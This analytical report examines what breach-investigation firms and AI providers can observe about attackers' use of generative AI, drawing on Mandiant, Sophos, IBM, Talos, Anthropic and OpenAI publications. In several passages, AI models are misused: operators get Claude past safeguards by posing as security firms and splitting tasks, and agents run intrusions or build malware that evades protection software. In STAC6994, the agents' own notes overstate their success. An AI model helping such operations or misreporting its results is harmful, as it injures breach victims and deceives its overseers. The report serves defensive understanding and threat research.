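# What incident-response firms report about attackers' use of generative AI

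## What incident responders and AI providers can each observe

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report on attackers' methods from Google's breach-investigation firm Mandiant, does not count 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Yet in November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that its own model, Claude, had done most of the work in an espionage campaign.

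Mandiant does incident response (IR), which means investigating a breach, removing the attacker and restoring the systems. Victims often hire an outside firm for this work. Anthropic and OpenAI are AI providers, companies that run models and can see what users ask of them. Google, which owns Mandiant, is both a responder and a provider. Responders work from the victim's machines and providers from their own customers' accounts, and the same intrusion can leave plenty of evidence in one place and almost none in the other. This report covers attackers who use AI on purpose, not incidents in which an AI laboratory's own agents escaped from a test.

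### One intrusion, two sets of records

Suppose a small criminal group wants the design files of a pump manufacturer with 400 employees. The group has an account with a commercial model and uses the model whenever possible.

The attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out who works at the manufacturer, which mail system it uses and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. Reading staff profiles and job advertisements doesn't touch anything the manufacturer owns, so it leaves no trace there. The firewall does record scans from an unfamiliar address, but they are mixed in with the other scans that any company receives on a normal day. The AI provider can see much more, including the account's registration details, the prompts, any uploaded files and the model's replies, and the manufacturer's name may well appear in them. But the provider may not know the attacker's purpose.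 In the campaign that Anthropic described, the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless alone.

Next the group asks the model for an email in a supplier's voice, inviting the accounts department to sign in and check an invoice. The victim is left with the message, its headers, the address of the fake sign-in page and perhaps a record of who clicked. None of this shows whether a person or a model wrote the text. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), the yearly report of another response firm, calls it nearly impossible to prove that a model wrote a phishing email, because a careful person could have written the same one. The provider can easily prove it because the request and every draft are in its log, but it cannot tell from the log whether anyone sent the email or fell for it. Occasionally a detail links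 the two sets of evidence, such as the email address in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) that someone had used to register a ChatGPT account and reportedly also to send phishing messages.

A clerk types her password into the fake page, and the group uses it to sign in through the company's remote-access gateway. Responders call the way in the initial infection vector; an exploited software flaw would be another. The gateway records a successful login as an account name, a time and a source address. If the email and the login record both survive, an investigator can attribute the entry to phishing. Otherwise, investigators may be able to say only that the attacker had a valid password, which Sophos puts in a catch-all category called "compromised credentials". The AI provider's log for this stage may be empty, since logging in with a password doesn't require a model.

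From here on, much depends on whether the group types its own commands or leaves them to an agent. A model only returns text. An agent is a model inside a program, called a harness or scaffolding, that acts on that text. The harness sends the model a goal and whatever the attackers know about the target. The model replies with a command, the harness runs it and sends back the output, and the model replies with the next command. The loop can run unattended for hours, or the operator can set it to stop for approval at chosen points.

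The group now needs to get from the clerk's laptop to the file server that holds the designs. This is lateral movement, an attacker's passage from the first compromised machine to others on the same network. The manufacturer's computers record new processes, remote logins and attempts to read stored passwords. These records look the same whether a person or a model chose the commands, because the model usually runs elsewhere. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a campaign, investigated by the security company Kaspersky, in which the model ran on the attackers' command-and-control server, the machine from which they steered their malware. The implant on the victim's computer contained no AI and only executed the commands it received. Kutscher does mention malware that queries a model while it runs, in which case the outgoing connection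 is itself a trace.

An agent can also leave indirect signs:

- **Pace.** Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike put hacking by hand at up to 40 commands an hour and the agent framework ARTEX at more than 1,500, in remarks that The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) relays.
- **Fumbling.** Investigators at Unit 42, the research and response arm of Palo Alto Networks, saw the trial and error of a language model in the commands on one victim's host.
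- **Names.** National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* passes on CrowdStrike's list of ARTEX markers, among them command-line parameters that contain "artx" or "artex".

The names are the best of these, and only until attackers change them. Ordinary scripts are fast too, and human beginners also fumble.

The provider of the agent's model has a log that is close to a transcript, because the model sends every command and receives every result as text. The log contains machine names, stolen passwords and the time between requests. It also contains the model's own account of its progress, which may be wrong, so confirming that a password worked requires evidence from the victim's systems.

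Even so, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) cautions that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, in which case each provider holds only part of the transcript. Resellers complicate the record further. One attacker reached Claude through a Chinese proxy service, according to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, a Russian-language account of CrowdStrike's research. If a group downloads a model and runs it on its own hardware, no provider has a log.

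Finally the group packs the designs into an archive and sends them out. The firewall may record a large transfer to an unfamiliar address in the middle of the night. Without firewall logs, investigators often cannot confirm that any data left, as Sophos found in its ransomware cases. The provider can observe the theft only if an AI agent carries it out or the stolen files pass through the model. Anthropic inferred that Claude was processing stolen files from a wide gap between the amount of data going in and the amount of text coming out, which fits a model sorting stolen material better than one writing explanations for a reader.

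### From a breach to a yearly report

A response firm gets its cases when a victim calls or a monitoring alert fires. Some callers have found the intruder themselves, and others have learned of the intrusion from the police or a ransom note. Kutscher reports that victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% the year before. Alerts come from managed detection and response (MDR), a subscription service in which a security firm continuously monitors a customer's systems and acts on what it finds. In Sophos's report, 69% of cases came from MDR and 31% from incident response. Sophos also offers its response team by the hour, so a customer can have one suspicious signal checked without paying for a full investigation.

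Investigators then collect what they can: logs from firewalls, gateways, mail servers and cloud services, records from endpoint detection software (which notes what each computer runs), copies of disks and memory, and any malware. There is often little to collect. Sophos found firewalls that by default keep their logs for seven days, and in some cases for 24 hours. Routers and VPN gateways typically lack detection software, and Kutscher describes intruders who stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days, while a standard policy keeps logs for 90. By then the record of how the intruders got in is gone, so investigators have little chance of learning whether a model helped.

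Each investigation counts as one case, or "engagement" at some firms. To produce statistics from several hundred cases, a firm has to record them in a common format. Sophos says it entered each investigation in the same 52 fields and went back to the lead investigator where something was unclear. It dropped cases that stayed unclear or might have exposed a customer. That left 661 cases, all from between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. An attack from November 2025 would not appear until the next edition, which is a long delay in a field that changes by the month. Mandiant reports its sample as more than 500,000 hours of investigation during 2025, not as a number of cases, so readers can't compare the sizes of the two samples.

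These reports repeatedly use two measures of time. Dwell time is how long an attacker is in a network before someone detects the intrusion. Breakout time, a CrowdStrike measure, is the time from first access to lateral movement.

Investigators share a vocabulary for attackers' methods in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that numbers each known technique. Its main version groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are aims such as gaining access or stealing data. T1021, for example, is the use of remote services, and T1021.004 narrows that to SSH, a standard way of logging in to another machine. If the pump manufacturer's intruder reached the file server over SSH, the entry would be T1021.004 whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic analysis (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), points out that the catalogue has no number for an agent that links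 the stages of an attack together or changes course without human intervention. A responder can therefore complete an ATT&CK profile of an intrusion without recording that AI was involved.

### From a flagged account to a ban report

Providers start with a user's account. Automated safeguards flag suspicious activity, and an analyst reads the account's history and looks for related accounts. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its report in November. Analysts also check what they read against outside evidence. One user in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described tactics against dissidents and critics, and OpenAI's staff searched open sources and found online activity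 consistent with some of those tactics.

Most of what providers publish is selected case studies. OpenAI has issued them since February 2024 and had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts by October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). This selection is quite different from Sophos's sorting of a year's casework. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says its cases are the most notable and novel ones and are not typical misuse. Anthropic labels each actor GTG (Generative Threat Group) plus a number; the group behind the espionage campaign is GTG-1002.

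Guru and colleagues did a statistical study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for breaking its rules on cyber activity, choosing those with enough detail to work from. They summarized what each account had done and matched the techniques in the summary to ATT&CK numbers. The result looks much like a responder's table, but it counts accounts rather than breaches. A user who wrote working malware but never released it would be included, even though a response firm would have no victim to visit. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude.

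### Exposed attacker servers

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the machines on which attackers run their agents, rather than from victims or providers. These machines accumulate prompts, logs, tools and sometimes the stolen data, and attackers occasionally leave the folders readable to anyone on the internet who finds the address. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) reports that four groups exposed their agent frameworks this way, which let CrowdStrike work out in detail how they had operated.

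On such a server, an investigator can read what the operator asked for, what the agent then ran, and against whom. In the pump manufacturer's case, the server might hold both the draft invoice email and the designs. This evidence is available even if the AI provider publishes nothing. It can also support weaker evidence. In the intrusion where Unit 42 inferred from clumsy commands that the attackers had used a model, the attackers' infrastructure later exposed their targeting profiles. The drawback is that this method finds careless attackers, and nobody knows how much careful ones resemble them.

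### Three grades of AI use

"AI-enabled" can describe a spell-checked email or a machine that breaks into a ministry. Three grades keep such cases apart.

In an **AI-assisted attack**, people use a model for some task, such as writing a lure or code, but run the intrusion themselves. One example is OpenAI's October 2025 case, in which users of the ChatGPT accounts wanted help with phishing and scripting.

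In an **agent-run intrusion**, an AI agent chooses and executes steps against the victim's systems, with people setting targets or stepping in at times. In GTG-1002, for example, people chose the targets and approved the main escalations, and Claude did most of the work in between. CrowdStrike, quoted in Geller (2026), *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, similarly distinguishes the use of AI to create tools from campaigns in which agents "make decisions and execute commands". An intrusion can become agent-run partway through. In a case Kaspersky reported, the attackers broke in by hand and brought in their agent about two weeks later.

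A **fully autonomous intrusion** is an agent-run intrusion in which no person makes a decision between the choice of target and the result. The nearest reported case involves a Russian-speaking group, one of the four in CrowdStrike's research. According to kv.by, the group started a seven-stage workflow with one command and left Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, largely free to choose how to break in. The single starting command does not prove that nobody intervened later, so the case is only a candidate. Another attacker in the same research had to prompt the model occasionally to keep it going, so his intrusions were agent-run but not fully autonomous.

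The higher grades are harder to prove. The pump manufacturer's own logs might not establish any grade. A provider that found the invoice email in its records could show AI assistance, and a log of commands and results could show an agent at work. To show full autonomy, an investigator would need records of the operator's side of the whole operation, complete enough to establish that no person decided anything after the target was chosen.

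## Mandiant's M-Trends 2026: AI in a year of breach investigations

Mandiant released *M-Trends 2026* on 23 March 2026 at RSAC, a security conference. Its statistics come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks that the firm identified in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* devotes one page to AI, with further remarks in the foreword and conclusion, and does not give the number of breaches in which attackers used it.

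Mandiant counts an attack in the year it is discovered. The median dwell time in 2025 espionage cases was 122 days, so a spy group that started using an AI agent in November 2025 and stayed hidden that long would first appear in the 2027 edition.

Mandiant doesn't publish the number of cases, but the report's table of attacker techniques allows a rough estimate. The smallest percentages in the table are 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2, which match one, two, three, four and five cases out of about 412. The larger percentages fit the same total. The figure for attackers who obtained AI tools for an operation is 0.2%, which is probably a single case. The true number could be much higher, since responders rarely see the attackers' own machines.

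### AI in Mandiant's own cases

The AI page combines Mandiant's casework with research by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks attackers well beyond the breaches Mandiant investigates. The page's broadest claim, based on GTIG's tracking, is that attackers increasingly used AI tools for "productivity gains" during 2025, particularly in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. Kutscher doesn't estimate how large the gains were.

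In its own investigations, Mandiant found attackers who used AI-themed lures, stole credentials for AI applications and targeted companies that develop AI. These findings reflect AI's popularity more than its use in attacks. A fake download page for a chatbot works because people want the chatbot, and attackers can build the page without using a model. An attacker with a stolen login could use a model under someone else's name, and the AI provider's records would then identify the wrong user, but Kutscher describes no such case.

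The page has only one named example of attackers using AI inside a victim's systems. It is QUIETVAULT, a program that steals credentials. Mandiant found it while investigating a supply-chain compromise, a type of attack that reaches victims through software they install. In this case the route was NPM, a package manager that programmers use to download ready-made JavaScript code. Once QUIETVAULT was running on a machine, it went through these steps:

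1. It checked whether the machine had AI command-line tools. With these, a programmer can type requests to a model and have it work on local files.
2. If it found such a tool, it ran a prompt that the attackers had written in advance, asking for a search for configuration files.
3. It tried to collect tokens for GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and for NPM. A token works like a password, so whoever holds it can often act as its owner.
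4. It copied any tokens it found to a publicly accessible GitHub repository.

An ordinary script can also search for configuration files. A model might recognise a useful file with an unexpected name, but Kutscher doesn't report whether the AI search found anything a script would have missed. QUIETVAULT fits best under AI-assisted attacks, because the attackers set the task beforehand and the model helped with one part of the theft.

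The QUIETVAULT malware carried its own AI prompt, so Mandiant could read it. Normally only the AI provider has an attacker's prompts. In this case the provider would normally receive only a request from the victim's own account to search the victim's own files. A provider that looks for attackers among its customers could easily miss this, and it would have no attacker's account to ban.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), a short version for managers, says more broadly that attackers "are weaponizing AI within compromised environments". Its only example is again QUIETVAULT.

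### Malware that queries a model

The foreword to the full report names two other malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. To evade detection, both query a large language model while they run. A security company with one copy of ordinary malware can often write a signature that detects the next, because the malware carries its code with it, but malware that gets new code from a model can look different each time it runs.

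Kutscher (2026), in *New Mandiant AI security report*, writes that attackers first used AI mainly to draft phishing emails and troubleshoot code, but by the end of 2025 were building models into malware to generate code on demand. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* similarly reports that GTIG saw mostly productivity uses in early 2025.

However, in announcing *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher credits the findings on PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL to GTIG's research and presents QUIETVAULT as the report's own evidence. GTIG began tracking 714 new malware families in 2025, and Mandiant's investigators encountered 126 of them, or about 18%. Kutscher doesn't report that the investigators encountered PROMPTFLUX or PROMPTSTEAL. The two families show that attackers have released malware of this kind, but not that it contributed to any breach in Mandiant's sample.

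### What "direct result" leaves open

Kutscher judges that 2025 was not "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", but he doesn't define "direct result", and what his claim means depends on the definition.

In the pump manufacturer example, a model wrote the fake invoice email, and a clerk typed her password into the attackers' page. If "direct" means that an AI system did the breaking in, this breach doesn't qualify. If it means that the breach would not have happened without AI, the answer depends on whether the clerk would have believed an email written by a person, which logs can't show. The judgement also concerns the year as a whole, so it would still hold if AI agents had run a handful of the intrusions.

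Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "human and systemic failures". Attackers could still have used AI in many of them. An unpatched server, for example, is a systemic failure that leaves the victim open to attack by a person or an AI agent, and AI may explain how the attackers found it so quickly.

Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) says attackers increasingly use AI, especially in the early phases of an attack. Responders have the least chance of recognising a model's work in those phases, so Mandiant could investigate a breach thoroughly and still miss the attackers' use of AI. Its judgement is therefore good evidence that familiar weaknesses still let attackers in, but much weaker evidence that the attackers worked without AI.

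The shorter *Executive Edition* lists the ways attackers use AI and then calls it "mission critical" to fix human and systemic failures, but it omits Mandiant's judgement of how much those uses mattered in 2025.

### Phishing by email and by phone

Email phishing's share of the breaches Mandiant investigates fell as chatbots became widely available. Kutscher reports that it was the initial infection vector in 22% of cases in 2022, 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. A common claim is that AI is driving a boom in phishing, because a model can write fluent, personal messages in many languages at very little cost. If such a boom were causing more of these breaches, phishing's share should have grown. Software exploits have been the most common initial vector every year since 2020, and accounted for 32% of cases in 2025.

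These shares cover only investigations where Mandiant could identify a vector, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Even among those, some phishing may be counted under stolen credentials, because Mandiant typically puts cases there if they first show up as a login with a valid password.

But stolen credentials also fell, from 16% in 2024 to 9% in 2025. Even if every stolen credential in both years had come from a phishing email, email phishing's total share would still have halved, from 30% to 15%. More phishing may be counted under "prior compromise", Mandiant's term for cases where one group gets in through another group's foothold, but that category grew only from 8% to 10%, too little to make up the difference.

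Earlier editions suggest phishing was changing before 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* (2024) listed the evolution of phishing techniques among its topics. The next edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025), drew on more than 450,000 hours of investigations from 2024, when stolen credentials were the second most common vector. Google Cloud (2025) linked their rise to infostealers (malware that harvests credentials from infected computers), an explanation that doesn't depend on generative AI.

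Kutscher points to better automated controls, such as mail filters, to explain the fall in email phishing. Mandiant's figures count only breaches, so attackers could be sending far more phishing emails while filters stop enough of them to reduce breaches. Phishing's share could also have shrunk because other kinds of attack grew.

Email phishing was still the second most common initial vector in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, at 12%, and Kutscher puts it at 15% for breaches of cloud systems. Attackers also send phishing emails after getting in by another route, and these emails can spread an intrusion without counting as its initial vector.

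Voice phishing, in which attackers trick people by phone, rose to second place worldwide with 11% of cases. Voice and email phishing together made up 17%, the same share as email phishing alone in 2023. The comparison is rough because Mandiant refined its categories for this edition, but it suggests that attackers still deceive people about as often as before and now do more of it by phone.

It is less clear whether AI is behind this shift. The report's conclusion links AI to a move towards "hyper-personalized, voice-based social engineering", but attributes that observation to Google's intelligence analysts, not to the investigations. Mandiant's statistics separate email phishing from interactive methods such as voice phishing, which involve "a live person steering the conversation in real-time". That person could use voice-cloning software or read a script written by a model. Kutscher doesn't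 say how many cases involved cloned voices, so the 11% can't be used to measure deepfake calls.

The two main campaigns that Kutscher describes could have worked without AI. GTIG labels unidentified clusters of activity "UNC" plus a number. One campaign came from UNC3944, which overlaps with the criminal group known as Scattered Spider. Its callers phoned company help desks, pretended to be employees and asked for password resets and changes to multi-factor authentication, the second check after a password. At a large company, the help desk worker may never have heard the employee's real voice. The other cluster, UNC6040, persuaded people to hand over credentials and to authorise an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate online application, which gave the attackers access to company data.

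Attackers can also personalise a call without AI. In several investigations, Mandiant found that attackers had stolen personal information such as customers' contact details and orders, and some groups later used such information in voice phishing. AI may well have helped with some calls, but Kutscher's statistics don't measure how often. He refers readers to separate Google research on UNC1069, a group that used AI-enabled social engineering against cryptocurrency firms.

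### From eight hours to 22 seconds

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then let another group take over, often to deploy ransomware. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes the fall to a change in how the groups do business rather than to AI agents.

Previously, the first group broke in, advertised the access on an underground forum and waited for a buyer. Now the second group often arranges access before the break-in. It may advertise for partners who can get into companies of a certain size or in a certain country, offering them 20% to 50% of the profits. The first group can then deliver the second group's malware as part of the original infection.

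Mandiant's way of measuring the hand-off produces very short times. It measures from the earliest activity in the network that investigators can attribute to an attacker to the earliest activity they can attribute to the second group. The arrival of the second group's malware counts even if nobody is using it yet, so a hand-off can take 22 seconds without anyone in that group being active at the time.

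One case from 2025 shows the stages at a slower pace. Someone visited a compromised website and was infected with FAKEUPDATES, a malicious downloader run by a group that Mandiant calls UNC1543. About 70 minutes later, UNC1543 handed off the access by using FAKEUPDATES to install VIPERTUNNEL, a tool associated with a ransomware group called UNC2165. UNC2165 waited about 45 minutes before exploring the network, then stole terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware. The hand-off time excludes those 45 minutes and covers only the earlier 70, which shrink to seconds when the second group's malware arrives with the first infection.

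Only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 incidents involved this division of labour, up from 4% in 2022. That is about 37 of an estimated 412 cases, so the exact median may depend on a few incidents. The trend towards closer cooperation is better supported, because attackers got in through a prior compromise in 30% of ransomware cases in 2025, double the share in 2024.

None of this requires an AI model, because an ordinary downloader can install a second program within seconds. Intrusions in general got longer, with median dwell time across all of Mandiant's cases rising from 11 days to 14. Kutscher attributes the increase largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean IT workers employed under false identities.

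## Sophos's Active Adversary Report 2026: one proven use of generative AI

Sophos released its Active Adversary Report 2026 on 25 February 2026, a month before *M-Trends 2026*. The company described AI as "adding scale and noise but not yet replacing attackers" in its announcement, which was carried in MEA Tech Watch's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026).

The report covers 661 cases up to October 2025, more than two-thirds of them from MDR. Sophos put a redacted version of the data online, so outsiders can check some of the counts. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees accounted for 84% of the cases, and manufacturers for about a fifth, so the imaginary pump manufacturer with 400 employees resembles many of the victims.

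These intrusions were also shorter than the ones Mandiant investigates, with a median dwell time of three days against Mandiant's 14. In MDR cases, where someone was already watching the network, the median was two days. If defenders remove an attacker that quickly, the attacker may never reach the point of using a model to sort stolen files. The sample is therefore better evidence of how intrusions begin than of how attackers might use AI later.

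### The deepfake video

In a year of casework, Sophos's responders verified one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video that reached the victim over social media. The victim promptly reported it to the security operations centre (the team that watches for attacks), and no incident response investigation followed. Sophos doesn't say whom the video imitated or what the sender wanted.

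The report does not make clear whether this incident is one of the 661. Sophos places it in "this year's case load", which could mean the selected cases or everything that came to the responders' attention. It may not have been counted, because there was no IR investigation, although it could have entered the dataset as an MDR case. The 661 cases therefore include either one proven use or none. How much undetected use either count could rule out depends on how often investigators would have recognised AI use.

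### Proving that a model wrote an email

Investigators can almost never prove that attackers used generative AI to write a phishing email, since a careful person could have written the same text. Sophos makes an exception for some deepfakes. A video gives investigators more evidence because the person it shows can say whether they recorded it. If the supposed sender of an email denies writing it, that only establishes that somebody impersonated them.

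Correct spelling and personal details don't prove that a model wrote a phishing email either. Users could once spot many phishing emails by their bad spelling, and Sophos warns that they can no longer rely on it. But some criminals write well without a model. Personal details may come from a model that summarised the target's public profiles, or from a person who copied them out of a stolen database.

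Sophos isn't quite consistent about which uses of AI are proven. In the report's introduction, it mentions "some provable uses of AI to supercharge phishing" and other scams, but it later calls the evidence on phishing lures anecdotal and lists only the video as verified.

Sophos records a root cause for each case, meaning the weakness that let the attackers' first step succeed. Phishing was the root cause in 42 of the 661 cases (6.35%). In another 278 (42.06%), investigators knew that the attackers had working credentials but not how they got them. Some of those credentials probably came from infostealers or from criminals who sell access, and others from phishing emails that left no record. If the credentials came from phishing in one in ten of those cases, the number of phishing cases would rise from 42 to about 70. In any of these 320 cases, 48% of the dataset, a model could have written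 the message that let the attackers in without Sophos being able to show it.

In Sophos's data, phishing's share more than doubled from the year before, while Mandiant's figure for email phishing fell from 14% to 6%. A sharp rise in AI-written lures would explain Sophos's increase, but so would a change in its sample of cases. Sophos suspects that its new hourly response service explains a fourfold rise in attempted business email compromise, in which criminals misuse a company's mail accounts for fraud. Most of those investigations involved stolen Microsoft 365 logins, which attackers often used to send more phishing emails.

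### The same tools as the year before

Sophos's stronger evidence against a transformation is that attackers' tools changed little. Only five of the 30 tools that investigators saw most often differed from the previous year's list. Among the programs included with Windows that attackers misused, only two of the top 30 were new. AnyDesk was still the most abused remote-access program, and WinRAR was still the most abused archiving program.

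The largest changes involved old tools. Use of Impacket, a collection of Python programs for working with Windows networks, rose 83%, while Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation product that criminals have long misused, barely made the top 35.

If AI had given attackers new techniques, a table like this should look different, so the continuity is good evidence against new kinds of malware. It is weak evidence about whether people or AI agents chose and ran the old tools, because the table would look much the same either way. Sophos describes two programs, HexStrike-AI and Villager, in which a model coordinates and launches attacks using existing tools.

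Attackers made their first attempt on Active Directory a median of 3.4 hours after getting in, 70% sooner than the year before. Active Directory is the Windows service that controls accounts and permissions across a company. Sophos doesn't attribute the speedup to AI, and better scripts or a different mix of cases could also explain it.

To spot an agent by its pace, investigators need a record of which commands ran and when, and they often didn't have one. Missing logs were the second most common of Sophos's miscellaneous findings, behind missing multi-factor authentication (59% of cases) and ahead of systems without protection software (29%). Cases in which the system had already deleted the logs doubled in a year.

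### Whether attackers have a reason to use AI

Sophos closes by asking why attackers would bother using AI when so many old methods still work. Its data support the premise. In the 52 cases where investigators could identify the exploited software flaw, the median attack came 322 days after the vendor had published an advisory or a fix, and attackers who have that long to use a known flaw don't need a model to discover a new one. One flaw in SonicWall's firewall software accounted for 35 of the 52 cases.

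The report also describes a phishing attack that used FlowerStorm, an existing phishing kit, and nothing in Sophos's account of it required generative AI. The attacker first sent employees a document through Dropbox, a file-sharing service, under a trusted colleague's name. A link in it led to a counterfeit login page that captured passwords and authentication tokens and replayed them within seconds, so victims approved the attacker's login as if it were their own. The attacker then sent a second wave of emails from one of the hijacked accounts. In a third wave nearly a week later, victims saw no authentication prompt because the company's systems still accepted the earlier approval. The three waves affected more than a fifth of the staff before responders stopped the attack.

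The argument gives good reason to doubt that attackers will get new methods from AI, but much less reason to doubt that they will use it to carry out existing methods with less effort. Sophos expects attackers to gain speed and volume, and unskilled people to manage attacks that were once beyond them. All of these gains come from making existing methods easier to carry out. A group that already phishes successfully by hand has good reason to use a model to phish ten times as many companies.

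Sophos's *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an experiment that suggests how much time AI can save attackers. Sophos's red team, staff who attack systems to test them, used an AI agent called OpenClaw and cut its reconnaissance of Active Directory from three days to three hours. The team spent more time building safety boundaries around the agent than running the test, a step that a criminal could skip.

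Criminals disagree about whether AI is worth the effort. Sophos found people on underground forums selling access to Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, and a known recruiter looking for a prompt engineer. Others dismissed AI and recommended human skill, or worried that it would take their malware-writing work. Forum posts are poor evidence of what happens in intrusions, since sellers exaggerate, but they suggest that the success of old methods has discouraged some criminals, but not others, from using AI.

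### A dozen agents on a rogue device

In February, Sophos called automation and orchestration obvious tasks for attackers to hand to AI, and said it would know in a year whether they had done so in 2026. The first substantial answer came in *AI Security 2026*, dated 20 July, which opens with an operation that Sophos found inside a customer's network in May and labelled STAC6994.

Analysts noticed a device that didn't belong there and that kept generating attack programs. On it, someone had set up a small software laboratory with about 12 AI agents, which worked through Cursor, a commercial programming assistant. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules and handled core operations, while others looked after tasks such as documentation and testing. Their aim was to get malicious programs past endpoint detection software. According to Sophos, the work went roughly like this:

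1. The agents read articles from a security company's research blog and extracted attack techniques from them.
2. They matched each technique to its ATT&CK entry and worked out which steps and tools would reproduce it.
3. A generator wrapped the attack code in layers of encryption and disguise to make new programs.
4. The agents ran these on virtual machines, one with Sophos's protection, one with CrowdStrike's and one as a control.
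5. They recorded the results, and the next version built on them.

The laboratory produced nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 techniques. Sophos estimates that the laboratory did weeks of work in days. In their notes, the agents claimed near-universal success against the protection software, but the analysts found the evidence didn't fully support this. The operator later deployed ransomware and stole data, so the laboratory was supporting real attacks.

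STAC6994 is still an AI-assisted attack rather than an agent-run intrusion. The agents attacked the operator's own test machines, a person reviewed the results, and Sophos found no AI in the deployed malware. Sophos observes that the only unfamiliar part was how the attacker developed the malware. A responder who saw only the finished malware at a later victim would probably have recorded an ordinary ransomware case.

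Sophos could prove the use of AI because the attacker left the laboratory on a device that Sophos analysts could examine. The company calls this unusual and concludes that there are probably more AI-assisted attacks than any security vendor can document. Its February count is probably too low for the same reason, since it includes only what investigators could prove.

A second case in *AI Security 2026* does not meet the February standard. During negotiations over a ransomware attack under the DragonForce brand, the criminals gave the victim a detailed analysis of the stolen data, covering the personal information it contained and the resulting legal risks. Sophos's responders "strongly suspect" that a model wrote it. The inference is reasonable, since reading many stolen files is tedious for people and easy for a model, but a criminal with patience or a legal background could have written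 it too.

The July report mixes casework with laboratory analysis, forum monitoring, other companies' research and telemetry from more than 625,000 customers. Sophos gives no new count of verified cases in it, so it can't serve as a second measurement of the same thing. Some of the outside research is also weaker evidence than it seems. Sophos cites Mandiant's 11% for voice phishing as part of a shift to social engineering driven by language models, but that figure doesn't separate calls that used AI from calls that didn't.

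Sophos's position on autonomous attacks changed less. It still considers fully autonomous campaigns unconfirmed at scale and treats Anthropic's GTG-1002 case as an anomaly. It is also careful about false alarms such as PromptLock, which the security company ESET announced in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware but which later turned out to be most likely an academic demonstration.

### IBM X-Force and Cisco Talos

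IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day as the Active Adversary Report. X-Force, IBM's security research and response team, drew on incident response, penetration tests (authorised attacks on a client's systems), the dark web and other intelligence. It reports percentages without giving the number of cases. IBM agrees with Sophos that AI has not changed attackers' playbooks, but makes a bolder claim about pace, saying that AI has "dramatically increased the speed, scale and efficiency" of their operations.

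The number that seems to support this is a 44% rise in attacks that began by exploiting a public-facing application, such as a company's web portal. In its press release, IBM (2026) attributed the rise largely to missing authentication controls and "AI-enabled vulnerability discovery". But on its page of highlights, IBM attributes the same rise to supply-chain attacks and doesn't mention AI. IBM's *2026 X-Force Threat Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a third explanation, citing the growing number of software flaws, misconfigurations and more complex applications.

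All of these may have contributed, but it is hard to tell from the casework which did. An investigator can establish that someone exploited a flaw in the web portal, but the record of how they found it, if any exists, is on the attacker's side. The press release also recommends AI-based defences, which IBM sells, so its emphasis on AI needs stronger support than a rise with several possible explanations. IBM has firmer evidence about ordinary weaknesses, because its responders and testers repeatedly found poor access controls, weak authentication and incomplete logs.

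Cisco Talos, the threat research and response arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, published its review of 2025 on 23 March 2026 (Cisco Talos, *How adversaries adapted in 2025*, 2026). The review combines response cases with far more automatic detections from computers, networks and email (Cisco Talos, *From the field to the report and back again*, 2026), so its statements about AI don't show what share of investigated breaches involved it. The announcement, Cisco Talos' *2025 Talos Year in Review*, lists three main themes, none of which is AI: the exploitation of both new and very old flaws, attacks on the systems that manage logins and trust, and attacks on central platforms.

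Christopher Marshall, who leads Talos, said in Cisco Talos' *Inside the Talos 2025 Year in Review* that attackers had mostly used AI to automate and scale parts of traditional attacks, especially social engineering. He also thought AI had "likely" sped up the exploitation of React2Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2025 that became the year's most targeted within three weeks. He inferred this from how quickly attackers exploited the flaw. The announcement attributes that speed to automated exploit development, publicly available sample code and well-coordinated attackers, none of which requires a generative model.

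In the first quarter of 2026, after the review, Talos documented a specific AI tool in a phishing campaign for the first time, according to Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026). Phishing was again the most common way into the networks Talos investigated that quarter. In that campaign, the attackers built a fake page with Softr, a website builder. They used a template and a feature that generates a site from a plain-language description, so they needed no code of their own, according to Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026). Softr pages can also send whatever victims type to an online spreadsheet.

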